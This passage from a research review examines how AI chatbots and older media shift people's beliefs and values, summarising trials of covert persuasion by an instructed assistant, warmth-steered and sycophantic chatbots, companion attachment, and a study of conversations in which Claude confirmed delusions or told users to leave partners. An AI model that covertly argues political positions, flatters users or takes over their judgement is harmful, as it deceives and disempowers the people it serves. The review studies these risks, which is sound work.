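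The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the trial ended but dropped it because the first effect was so small. The trial therefore did not measure how long the overt effect lasts, though that effect was large. If it faded as the effect in the pilot did, about a sixth of it (0.06 SD) would remain after nine weeks, close to the effect of the covert argument on the people it reached.

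### What users noticed

Even one or two sentences affected how people rated the assistant. The stealth group found it slightly more biased and slightly more eager to persuade than the control group did, and was 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The group's trust did not measurably fall. It also sent about as many messages as the others, but the payments may have kept people talking to an assistant they would otherwise have stopped using.

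These small differences in average ratings do not show how many people realised that the assistant had a position on basic income, and most users could have missed it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would drive away users and make the effort easier to detect. As a further check, they generated replies to 437 real opening messages under an openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored these 0.41 SD lower than the stealth replies.

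This conclusion is well supported for the kind of campaign the trial tested, in which someone adds an instruction about one policy to a general assistant. Several features of the trial limit how far the conclusion generalises.

The trial covered one issue, and the effect would probably be even smaller on a subject where people have firmer views, such as abortion. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or steer it towards slanted sources.

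The trial also differs from a campaign because the assistant argued against each person's own view, whereas a company that favoured basic income would argue for it with everyone. The stealth effect was 0.057 SD among opponents, who were given arguments in favour, and 0.022 SD among supporters, who were given arguments against. The assistant worked in the case for the policy more easily than the case against it, so the combined figure of 0.034 SD may understate the effect of a campaign in favour and overstate the effect of one against.

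Participants had only four weeks' experience with the assistant when the covert arguments began, and they used it mainly as a tool. The effect was larger among those who trusted it more (0.060 vs. 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how a companion would influence someone who had confided in it for a year.

The most important limit for value drift is that basic income has to come up in conversation, while a general outlook can influence answers on many subjects. For example, an assistant could treat every problem as a matter of individual choice, including in answers about debt, divorce or a sick parent. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad political slant would alter many answers and so give outside auditors more to find. That is a good reply when a company changes an existing system, but if the slant has been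 there from the start, auditors have no earlier version to compare it with.

### A chatbot made warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines the bond between people and AI, which was missing from the trial of covert argument. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

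The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by training a set of numbers that they could add to the internal activity of its language model, Llama 3.1, while it wrote. Adding the numbers made its replies more personal and friendly, and subtracting them made it colder and more formal. They produced five versions of the chatbot by scaling the numbers up or down.

Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares participants who used the warmer versions with those who used the colder ones, in points out of 100.

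| Outcome | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| Saw the chatbot as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believed that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relied on the chatbot between sessions or acted on its advice | +2.7 |
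| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

The moderate warmth setting had the strongest effects on attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 commercial models on the same scale. The typical model released in 2025 scored a little over halfway between the unmodified Llama and the moderate setting, and newer models tended to be warmer than older ones.

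Participants' enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions over the month. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness when each week's conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Much of that rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot.

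Kirk and colleagues were worried about people who liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder to leave it, a pattern found in 23% of participants. Compared with a cold chatbot that discussed policy, a warm one that discussed personal matters led to one more such case for every 11 users. A month of using the warm chatbot had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health. These cases are early signs of dependence in a general population, not diagnoses, and four weeks is too short to show whether they develop into anything worse.

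### Beliefs about whether AI is conscious

The shift in beliefs about consciousness is the result closest to value drift. Using one chatbot changed what participants believed about AI in general, although nobody presented the study as an argument about consciousness. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and on average they still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. But beliefs about AI consciousness could influence later debates about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration or legal rights.

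In a parallel study, 1,506 other people used the same five versions only once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were 0.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, a difference that chance could explain. Kirk and colleagues infer that changing this belief takes repeated contact.

Their comparison does not quite establish this. They asked the four-week group at the end of the final session, but the others after a month without the chatbot. A single conversation might have had an effect that wore off before anyone measured it. The researchers also did not follow up with the four-week group, so its change in belief might fade too.

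Comparing warm and cold versions also overstates the effect of choosing a warm chatbot over an ordinary one. Belief in AI consciousness rose roughly linearly with warmth, so the warmer versions probably raised it by 2 to 3 points compared with the unmodified model, about half the difference between the warm and cold versions.

Besides their warmer tone, the warmer versions expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. A chatbot that describes a feeling implies that it has one, and participants may have partly believed this. In the researchers' tests, warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may be a response to flattery. The experiment shows the combined effect of these traits, but not which of them mattered.

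### Memory mattered less than contact

Memory can help make a system feel like a person, so it was reasonable to expect it to have large effects. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did notice it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those who had the version with memory gave an average score of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the rest.

Giving the chatbot memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including how much people liked it and how they felt after a month. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (+3.0 points) and AI seem slightly more conscious (+4.5 points). Warm versions without memory gave people a stronger impression of being remembered than cold versions did, which may explain why real memory added so little.

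*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use. Personalisation also affected some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

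The three-week trial of chatbot flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 participants, also makes it less likely that memory is the main source of a user's bond with a chatbot in the first month. Users of the sycophantic chatbot and of the neutral one both felt increasingly understood, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But a few weeks of short chats give a system little worth remembering, and memory could matter more with an assistant that someone has talked to throughout a divorce.

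### Bonds with a chatbot that people did not choose

Researchers assigned participants in these trials to use a chatbot. People who seek out a companion app are likely to bond with it more readily. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a close family member. The trials can show whether such a bond also starts to form in people who were not looking for one.

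OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial, first reported in 2025, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how preferences changed among the 981 people who met the trial's requirements. The share who would choose AI to discuss a personal matter rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both).

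The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these overall changes could have other causes. But the researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal subjects. This suggests that personal conversation, not just daily use of ChatGPT, changed whom people wanted to confide in.

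An experiment in the same paper found a similar effect after only five minutes of talking about an emotional experience. Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70% would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. This held whether people had originally asked for a human or an AI.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had a better comparison group but far fewer people. It assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ on average in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, so it rules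 out a large average effect but not a smaller one.

Some participants seem to have responded more than others. Those who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships, usually a good one. Loneliness at the start did not predict this. However, the trial did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so a general tendency to give high ratings could produce part of the link; participants also attributed some human qualities to the word games.

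The sycophantic chatbot tested by Ibrahim and colleagues also weakened people's preference for seeking advice from close friends and family over the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used a neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), although they did not spend less time with other people.

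Confiding more in an assistant and less in friends can increase drift even if the assistant never argues for anything, because in the averaging model it would strengthen the assistant's pull and weaken the pull back. As a rough illustration, suppose the two pulls changed in the same proportion as people's preferences did in the trial by Shi and colleagues, so that the assistant's pull grew by about a quarter and the pull back shrank by 7%. The share of the gap that a user eventually closes would rise from 10% to 13%. This calculation treats stated preferences as behaviour, which the researchers did not track.

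People who finish a month of daily tasks are also unusual. The OpenAI and MIT trial enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 were in the final analysis. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, warn that long trials attract particular kinds of people, lose some of them along the way, and may change the behaviour of those who know that researchers are logging their conversations. These participants may be less willing to confide in a chatbot, which would make a strong bond less likely.

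### Why manner moved beliefs when argument did not

If answers about AI consciousness had a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the 4.9-point shift in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would be about 0.2 SD. That would be nearly six times the average effect of stealth persuasion on views of basic income, and about three times the effect on the people the persuasion reached. The difference is large enough to matter, though the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one, while the stealth persuasion trial compared a persuasive assistant with an ordinary one.

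Exposure is probably the main reason for the difference. A chatbot's manner is present in every reply, so everyone in a warm group encountered it in every session for four weeks. Only half of the stealth group saw a short argument, typically once or twice in eight weeks. A second reason is that talking to a chatbot feels like direct evidence about AI but gives people no experience of living on a basic income. Many people have also had little reason to form a view on whether machines can be conscious, and they have few friends who would argue with them about it.

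These explanations imply different effects on values. If the change comes from constant exposure, an emphasis that runs through all of a system's answers, such as putting personal goals first, could have more effect than any covert campaign on a policy. If the change depends on the chatbot itself being the subject, its manner might alter beliefs about AI but not the rest of a person's outlook. Neither trial can distinguish between the two explanations, because Velez and colleagues did not vary the assistant's manner, and Kirk and colleagues have so far reported only outcomes about the chatbot, AI and the user's own wellbeing.

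Kirk and colleagues did collect data on whether a bond with an AI system makes its arguments more persuasive. Participants assigned to discuss policy talked to a chatbot that argued for various British proposals, and rated their support before and after each conversation. All participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot once a week. The researchers are reporting those results in a separate paper. If people moved further towards the views of a warm chatbot than a cold one, and the gap grew over the four weeks, that would be the first good evidence that a bond has this effect. If warmth made no difference even after a month, the small effect of covert persuasion would be a better guide to companions' influence than it is now.

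## Observation of real use and of changing language

In trials that last for weeks, people use a chatbot that researchers set up for them, whereas conversation logs, podcast archives and repeated surveys show what people do without an assigned task. Some of these records cover more than a million conversations or several years, so they can include rare cases that a trial with a thousand participants would probably miss.

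Observational studies usually lack a comparison group, so they can't show what the same people would have thought or said without AI. People who don't use AI are a poor comparison because they already differ from users, including in their politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found a persistent partisan gap in American workplaces, with Democrats reporting more use of AI than Republicans.

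### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two outside colleagues published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a search for signs that Claude was undermining its users' judgement. They examined about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

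One of their examples is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by wrongly convincing her that the land is only scrub, her value judgement by pressing her into putting economic needs above nature, or her actions by drafting a public comment that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers looked for features that make such distortion more likely. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The table combines the definitions used in the study with the rates Anthropic published alongside the study.

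| Potential for distorted | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

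Mild cases are close to ordinary advice, as when someone occasionally asks Claude's opinion on a moral question but still makes up their own mind.

The scale also rests on the view that people must discover their own values, so a direct answer to a moral question scores worse than a reply that sets out several perspectives. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. But a user who grew up expecting elders or clergy to settle such questions might see nothing wrong with a direct answer, so the scale leans towards self-direction, one of Schwartz's ten values.

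About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

In the severe cases about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, after hearing only one side. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely objected to them. Conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation, whereas requests for moral verdicts usually did not escalate.

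Verdicts like these could shift a population's average values only if they tended to favour the same values, such as self-protection over commitment. The study categorised whom Claude judged and how, but not which values its verdicts favoured.

### What a rare rate amounts to

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 48,000 would have severe potential to distort value judgements. Another 1.4 million would have mild potential to distort value judgements.

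These are numbers of conversations, and one person in a crisis may account for dozens. Vulnerable users and those attached to Claude had higher rates. If the cases were spread evenly across all users, someone with three conversations a day would have a severe value-judgement case about once every two years. Many people use Claude for programming, so a companion app could have much higher rates.

The numbers also do not show how many people changed their views. The classifier analyzed one conversation at a time, with no record of the user's earlier views or what happened next. It could not determine whether the partner Claude called abusive really was, or what the user would have concluded after talking to a friend instead.

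The researchers looked for signs that harm had followed, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements in the main sample, but this is weak evidence that no values changed, because a person who has fully adopted a new value has no reason to regret it.

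Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase.

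The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the new models to be the only cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer ratings complaining about such mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to other conversations. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted on the advice or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversations highly. A company that trained its models on such ratings would get little warning about errors that users never discover. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses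 to score possible replies during training, and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Words that chatbots use unusually often are much easier to track than values. Unscripted speech is the better evidence that people have adopted these words, because speakers have to come up with the words themselves. Counting them in written text isn't enough, because a writer may have pasted in a chatbot's sentence.

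In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do. They had several GPT models polish abstracts, emails, school essays and other texts written before ChatGPT's release, and recorded which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then searched for these words in podcasts. A later version of the study covers 824,634 mostly unscripted episodes, up to April 2026.

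A word can also become popular for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, the researchers compared each word with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mix so that its frequency matched the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later gap between the two frequencies is their estimate of ChatGPT's influence.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control 13 to 18 months after the release. In education and business podcasts the gap was a little over 30%, and in sports podcasts "delve" fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. The researchers found no comparable rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, which is good evidence that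 the rise was not part of a fashion already under way.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared the frequency of 20 words associated with AI with that of their synonyms across 1,326 episodes from 17 podcasts. The AI-associated words rose by roughly a fifth on average, while their synonyms barely changed. If podcasters were simply talking more about research, "explore" and "investigate" should have become more common along with "delve". The result is stronger evidence against a change of subject than against the words simply becoming fashionable, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI was the cause.

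To test the influence on individuals, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

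Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common than their controls. People may keep habits they haven't noticed but avoid those they associate with AI, much as Kulveit and colleagues expected societies to develop "cultural antibodies".

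Values may not spread in the same way, because a word is easier to adopt. People can start saying "mug" without giving up a conviction or getting into an argument with friends. They also choose words largely automatically when they speak, while a value such as security or equality is supported by years of experience and many other attitudes. Two people who both say "delve" can still disagree about most things. The podcast studies show that chatbots can change habits across a population without anyone intending it, but they did not measure speakers' opinions, so they can't show whether people who adopted more of ChatGPT's words also moved towards its views.

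### Writing that becomes more alike

AI can also change the content of what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email asking for leave. A randomly chosen group got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

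When Indians and Americans wrote with AI suggestions, their texts became more alike, mostly because the Indian texts moved towards the American style. A program that guessed the writer's country from an email was right 83% of the time for emails written without AI and 60% of the time for those written with it. The change went beyond corrected grammar. Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who used the suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

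Participants also filled in a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire after writing. The researchers used it to confirm that the two national groups differed, and found differences on eight of the ten values. They did not use it to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values. They could have tested this directly by comparing Indians who wrote with AI to those who wrote without it, though 60 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

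An assistant can also weaken or alter an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a language model were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have let it write more.

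In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students made small revisions that went in various directions, while the models made large ones that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, and a model reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

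The student's opinion stays the same when this happens, but readers see a different one. Public debate could therefore become more uniform while private views stay as varied as before. Writers may also come to agree with what the assistant wrote for them, as in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments with slanted suggestions.

Published writing shows less convergence than these experiments suggest. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but that trend began before ChatGPT was available. Vocabulary became more varied. Papers shared more phrases with one another from 2021 onwards, but this overlap had returned to its historical level by 2026.

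In a related study, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers trained programs to recognise scientists' native languages from their English. The programs became less accurate over time, but most of the decline came before chatbots, around 2016, when machine translation improved. The later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. The traces of the native language faded considerably more when the researchers had a language model rewrite the texts. AI can evidently make writing more alike, but in these two bodies of scientific work it has so far added little to changes that were already happening.

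### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, unlike studies of conversation logs or word counts. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to continue, and they later used it more for company and told it more about themselves, even after allowing for how much they had done these things at first.

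People who used Character.AI more at the second survey tended to spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. Both links were weak. People whose use was one standard deviation higher spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with others. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether Character.AI displaced human company or lonely people turned to Character.AI. In the much shorter Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, which assigned people at random, companion use had no detectable average effect on social health.

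Dropout makes the results less certain. Sixty-three per cent of participants did not return, many because they had left the platform where they were recruited. Intensive users were less likely to return, so the follow-up under-represents the people who might have changed most. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured between people who returned and people who did not, but they could not adjust for any others.

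The study did not measure political opinions, moral beliefs or values. It is relevant to value drift only indirectly, because in the averaging model, less time with friends and relatives would weaken the pull back toward their views.

### Panels that follow the same people

No published panel survey appears to have linked chatbot use to changes in people's values over several years. The existing panels mostly ask about AI itself:

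- Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart, about their awareness, use and perceptions of language models.
- Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* is the sixth in a series that asks the same Americans how they use AI and what they think of it.
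- *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* surveyed 524 students at three Chinese universities four times over 18 months about their use of AI and dependence on it. It reports that every student completed every survey, which is so unusual that the results need caution.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers should pair long records of conversations with established questionnaires, including Schwartz's. Panels that already measure values, like the German ones that Smallenbroek and colleagues used, could add a few questions about chatbots at little cost. Researchers could then compare the same people before and after they started using a chatbot, so that stable differences between users and non-users would not distort the results.

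Researchers would also need to know what the chatbots had been telling people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that without a record of past answers, scholars can't later study how those answers affected outcomes such as voting. It recommends daily or weekly audits on a wide range of topics. The studies of word use were easier to do because, for about 18 months, most users were talking to a single model with distinctive habits.

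Even with such a record from a panel, researchers would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had changed people's values. People often start confiding in a chatbot when something else in their life changes, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, and that event could alter their values by itself. Researchers can isolate the chatbot's effect more convincingly when access depends on something people did not choose, such as whether they left school the year before an AI tutor arrived.

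## Natural experiments with television, radio and textbooks

Older media have often reached one town or school cohort before the next, for reasons unrelated to what people there believed. Researchers call this a natural experiment. They compare how views changed in groups that had the new source and in groups that did not. The comparison is fair if both groups' views would otherwise have changed in the same way, so researchers usually check whether they did in earlier years. Some of these studies cover a decade or more of ordinary use, far longer than any trial of a chatbot.

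### The persuasion rate

A message can win over only people who encounter it and don't already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, therefore compare studies by the persuasion rate, which is the share of these people who change:

**persuasion rate = difference in outcome ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)**

In their example, a campaign mails people a reminder to vote, and turnout rises by 1 percentage point. Only 10% of the group received the reminder, and 80% would have voted anyway, so only 2% of the group both received it and still needed persuading. The 1-point rise is half of that 2%, which makes the persuasion rate 50%.

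A persuasion rate can therefore be high even when the change in the population is very small. The table gives some of the rates DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated.

| Source | Outcome | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Free ten-week subscription to the Washington Post | Voting Democratic for governor | 19.5% |
| Doorstep canvassing in New Haven | Turning out to vote | 15.6% |
| Independent television station in Russia | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 7.7% |
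| Newspaper endorsement that readers did not expect | Supporting Al Gore | 6.5% |
| Newspaper endorsement that readers expected | Supporting Al Gore | 2.0% |
| One to three mailed reminders | Turning out to vote | 1.0% |

The two endorsement results suggest that readers adjust for a slant they know about. People who think a chatbot is neutral would have no reason to do this.

Applying the same formula to the trial by Velez and colleagues gives a persuasion rate of at least 21% for the overt conversation about basic income, measured within minutes, and roughly 2% for eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

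*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for these rates often overstates the share of people who change because of a message. The effects may also come from something other than slant. In the newspaper experiment, a free subscription to the conservative Washington Times raised the Democratic vote as well, though the increase was not statistically significant.

### Fox News

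The conservative channel Fox News started in October 1996. Cable companies had limited room for channels and made their agreements with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared presidential results from 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. The Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News by 2000 than in towns that didn't. The two groups of towns showed no such difference in elections before Fox existed.

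About 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so the national effect was only 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 200,000 votes. That was probably enough to decide a very close election. Republican Senate candidates also gained, even though Fox did not directly cover most of their races, which suggests a general shift towards the party.

The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. In one version of the calculation, having Fox News in a town's cable package raised the share of residents who had watched it in the past week by 12.7 percentage points and the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. After a small correction for turnout, this gives a rate of 3.4%. Another version gives 8.3%. If only people who watched for at least half an hour without a break count as viewers, the rates rise to between 11% and 28%, because the same change in votes is divided among fewer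 viewers. Researchers who study chatbots must similarly decide whether one passing sentence counts as exposure.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. With better data, the original method gives a vote effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu used a different natural experiment, based on channel numbers on the cable menu. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and local cable companies had assigned the numbers somewhat haphazardly. A moderately lower number led people to watch Fox News for about 2.5 more minutes a week and raised the Republican vote among those viewers by 0.3 percentage points. The liberal channel MSNBC had no clear effect.

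They used these results to build a model of viewing and voting. It implies that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The channel's audience grew over those years and its coverage moved further to the right. The later figures warrant more caution than the first, because they extrapolate from a few minutes of extra viewing to removing an entire channel.

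In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, watching a channel for an hour a week moves a viewer just over 5% of the way to the channel's position in a year. This figure can be compared directly with the averaging model, where the invented assistant that closed 1% of the gap each month was about twice as fast. But in Martin and Yurukoglu's model, viewers' ideology changes only through what they watch, so friends and family never pull them back.

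They also simulated ten years of viewing. When viewers preferred channels close to their own views, opinion began to split into two camps, although polarisation rose by only about 2.5%. When the researchers removed this preference, extreme views became rarer and the population as a whole moved to the right, because Fox was further from the centre than its rivals. Most people seem to choose a chatbot for reasons other than its politics, so the second simulation may be closer to how people use chatbots for now.

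DellaVigna and Kaplan also found a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, where viewers had more rival sources. Miho (2023) studied Sinclair, a conservative company that owns local television stations, and found its effect concentrated in isolated counties, which had shrinking populations and few immigrants or graduates. People exposed to its stations became more likely to vote Republican in 2016, but no more likely to support traditional Republican policies. Xenophobic attitudes increased among those without a college education.

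### Entertainment that argued for nothing

Brazil's largest television network, Rede Globo, built its audience on evening soap operas. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea examined 115 of them from 1965 to 1999. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Brazilian women had 6.3 children on average in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000.

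Governments often gave out broadcasting licences as political favours, so Globo's signal reached some areas years before others. Its arrival was unrelated to earlier birth rates or to how fast they had been falling. In areas with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points (6%) lower, similar to the effect of two more years of schooling. The fall was 11% among women aged 35 to 44, with no clear change among those under 25, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

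In the published version of the study, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) conclude that Globo's soap operas, and not just television itself, helped reduce births. The arrival of a rival network, which showed imported Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect on births, as it might have if television reduced births simply by filling people's evenings. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name children after that year's soap opera characters.

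Even if Globo's coverage had grown from none of the population to all of it, a 6% reduction would explain only about an eighth of the fall in Brazil's fertility rate between 1970 and 1991. The census data also can't show whether women came to want smaller families or felt freer to have the small families they already wanted.

Entertainment can also have political effects many years later. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei studied Mediaset, the Italian television network owned by Silvio Berlusconi, which reached some places earlier than others in the 1980s. At the time, it showed light entertainment and no news. People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections.

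The effect came mainly from people who were very young or elderly when Mediaset arrived, since they watched the most. Those who had watched as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less involved in civic life, which may have made them more receptive to simple political messages. A chatbot that weakened pupils' ability to check an argument could likewise affect their politics later, without trying to persuade them or even mentioning a party.

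Stories can also change what people believe others accept. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck, reports a randomised trial of this in Rwanda. For a year, some communities listened to a radio drama about reconciliation between groups, while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed some of its listeners' behaviour and their sense of what was normal in their community, for instance on marriage between groups. It did much less to change their personal beliefs, so a survey of those beliefs could miss this kind of change.

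### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high-school textbooks at different times. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered timing to test whether the politics textbooks changed students' views. The government's stated aim, in an education ministry document, was for schooling to give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system".

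In each province, pupils who started high school in a certain year studied the new books for three years, while pupils one year ahead kept using the old ones. The university entrance exam tested each group on its own books, so the older pupils had little reason to read the new ones.

The new books used the word "democracy" 282 times, up from 11, and "election" 120 times, up from 2, while uses of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. They presented democracy as orderly participation under the leadership of the Communist Party, and warned that markets left to themselves cause waste and widen income gaps.

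In spring 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students from the same province who had used different textbooks, and adjusted for differences between year groups that also appeared in provinces where the books had not changed. The table shows how far the new books moved students in the direction the government wanted.

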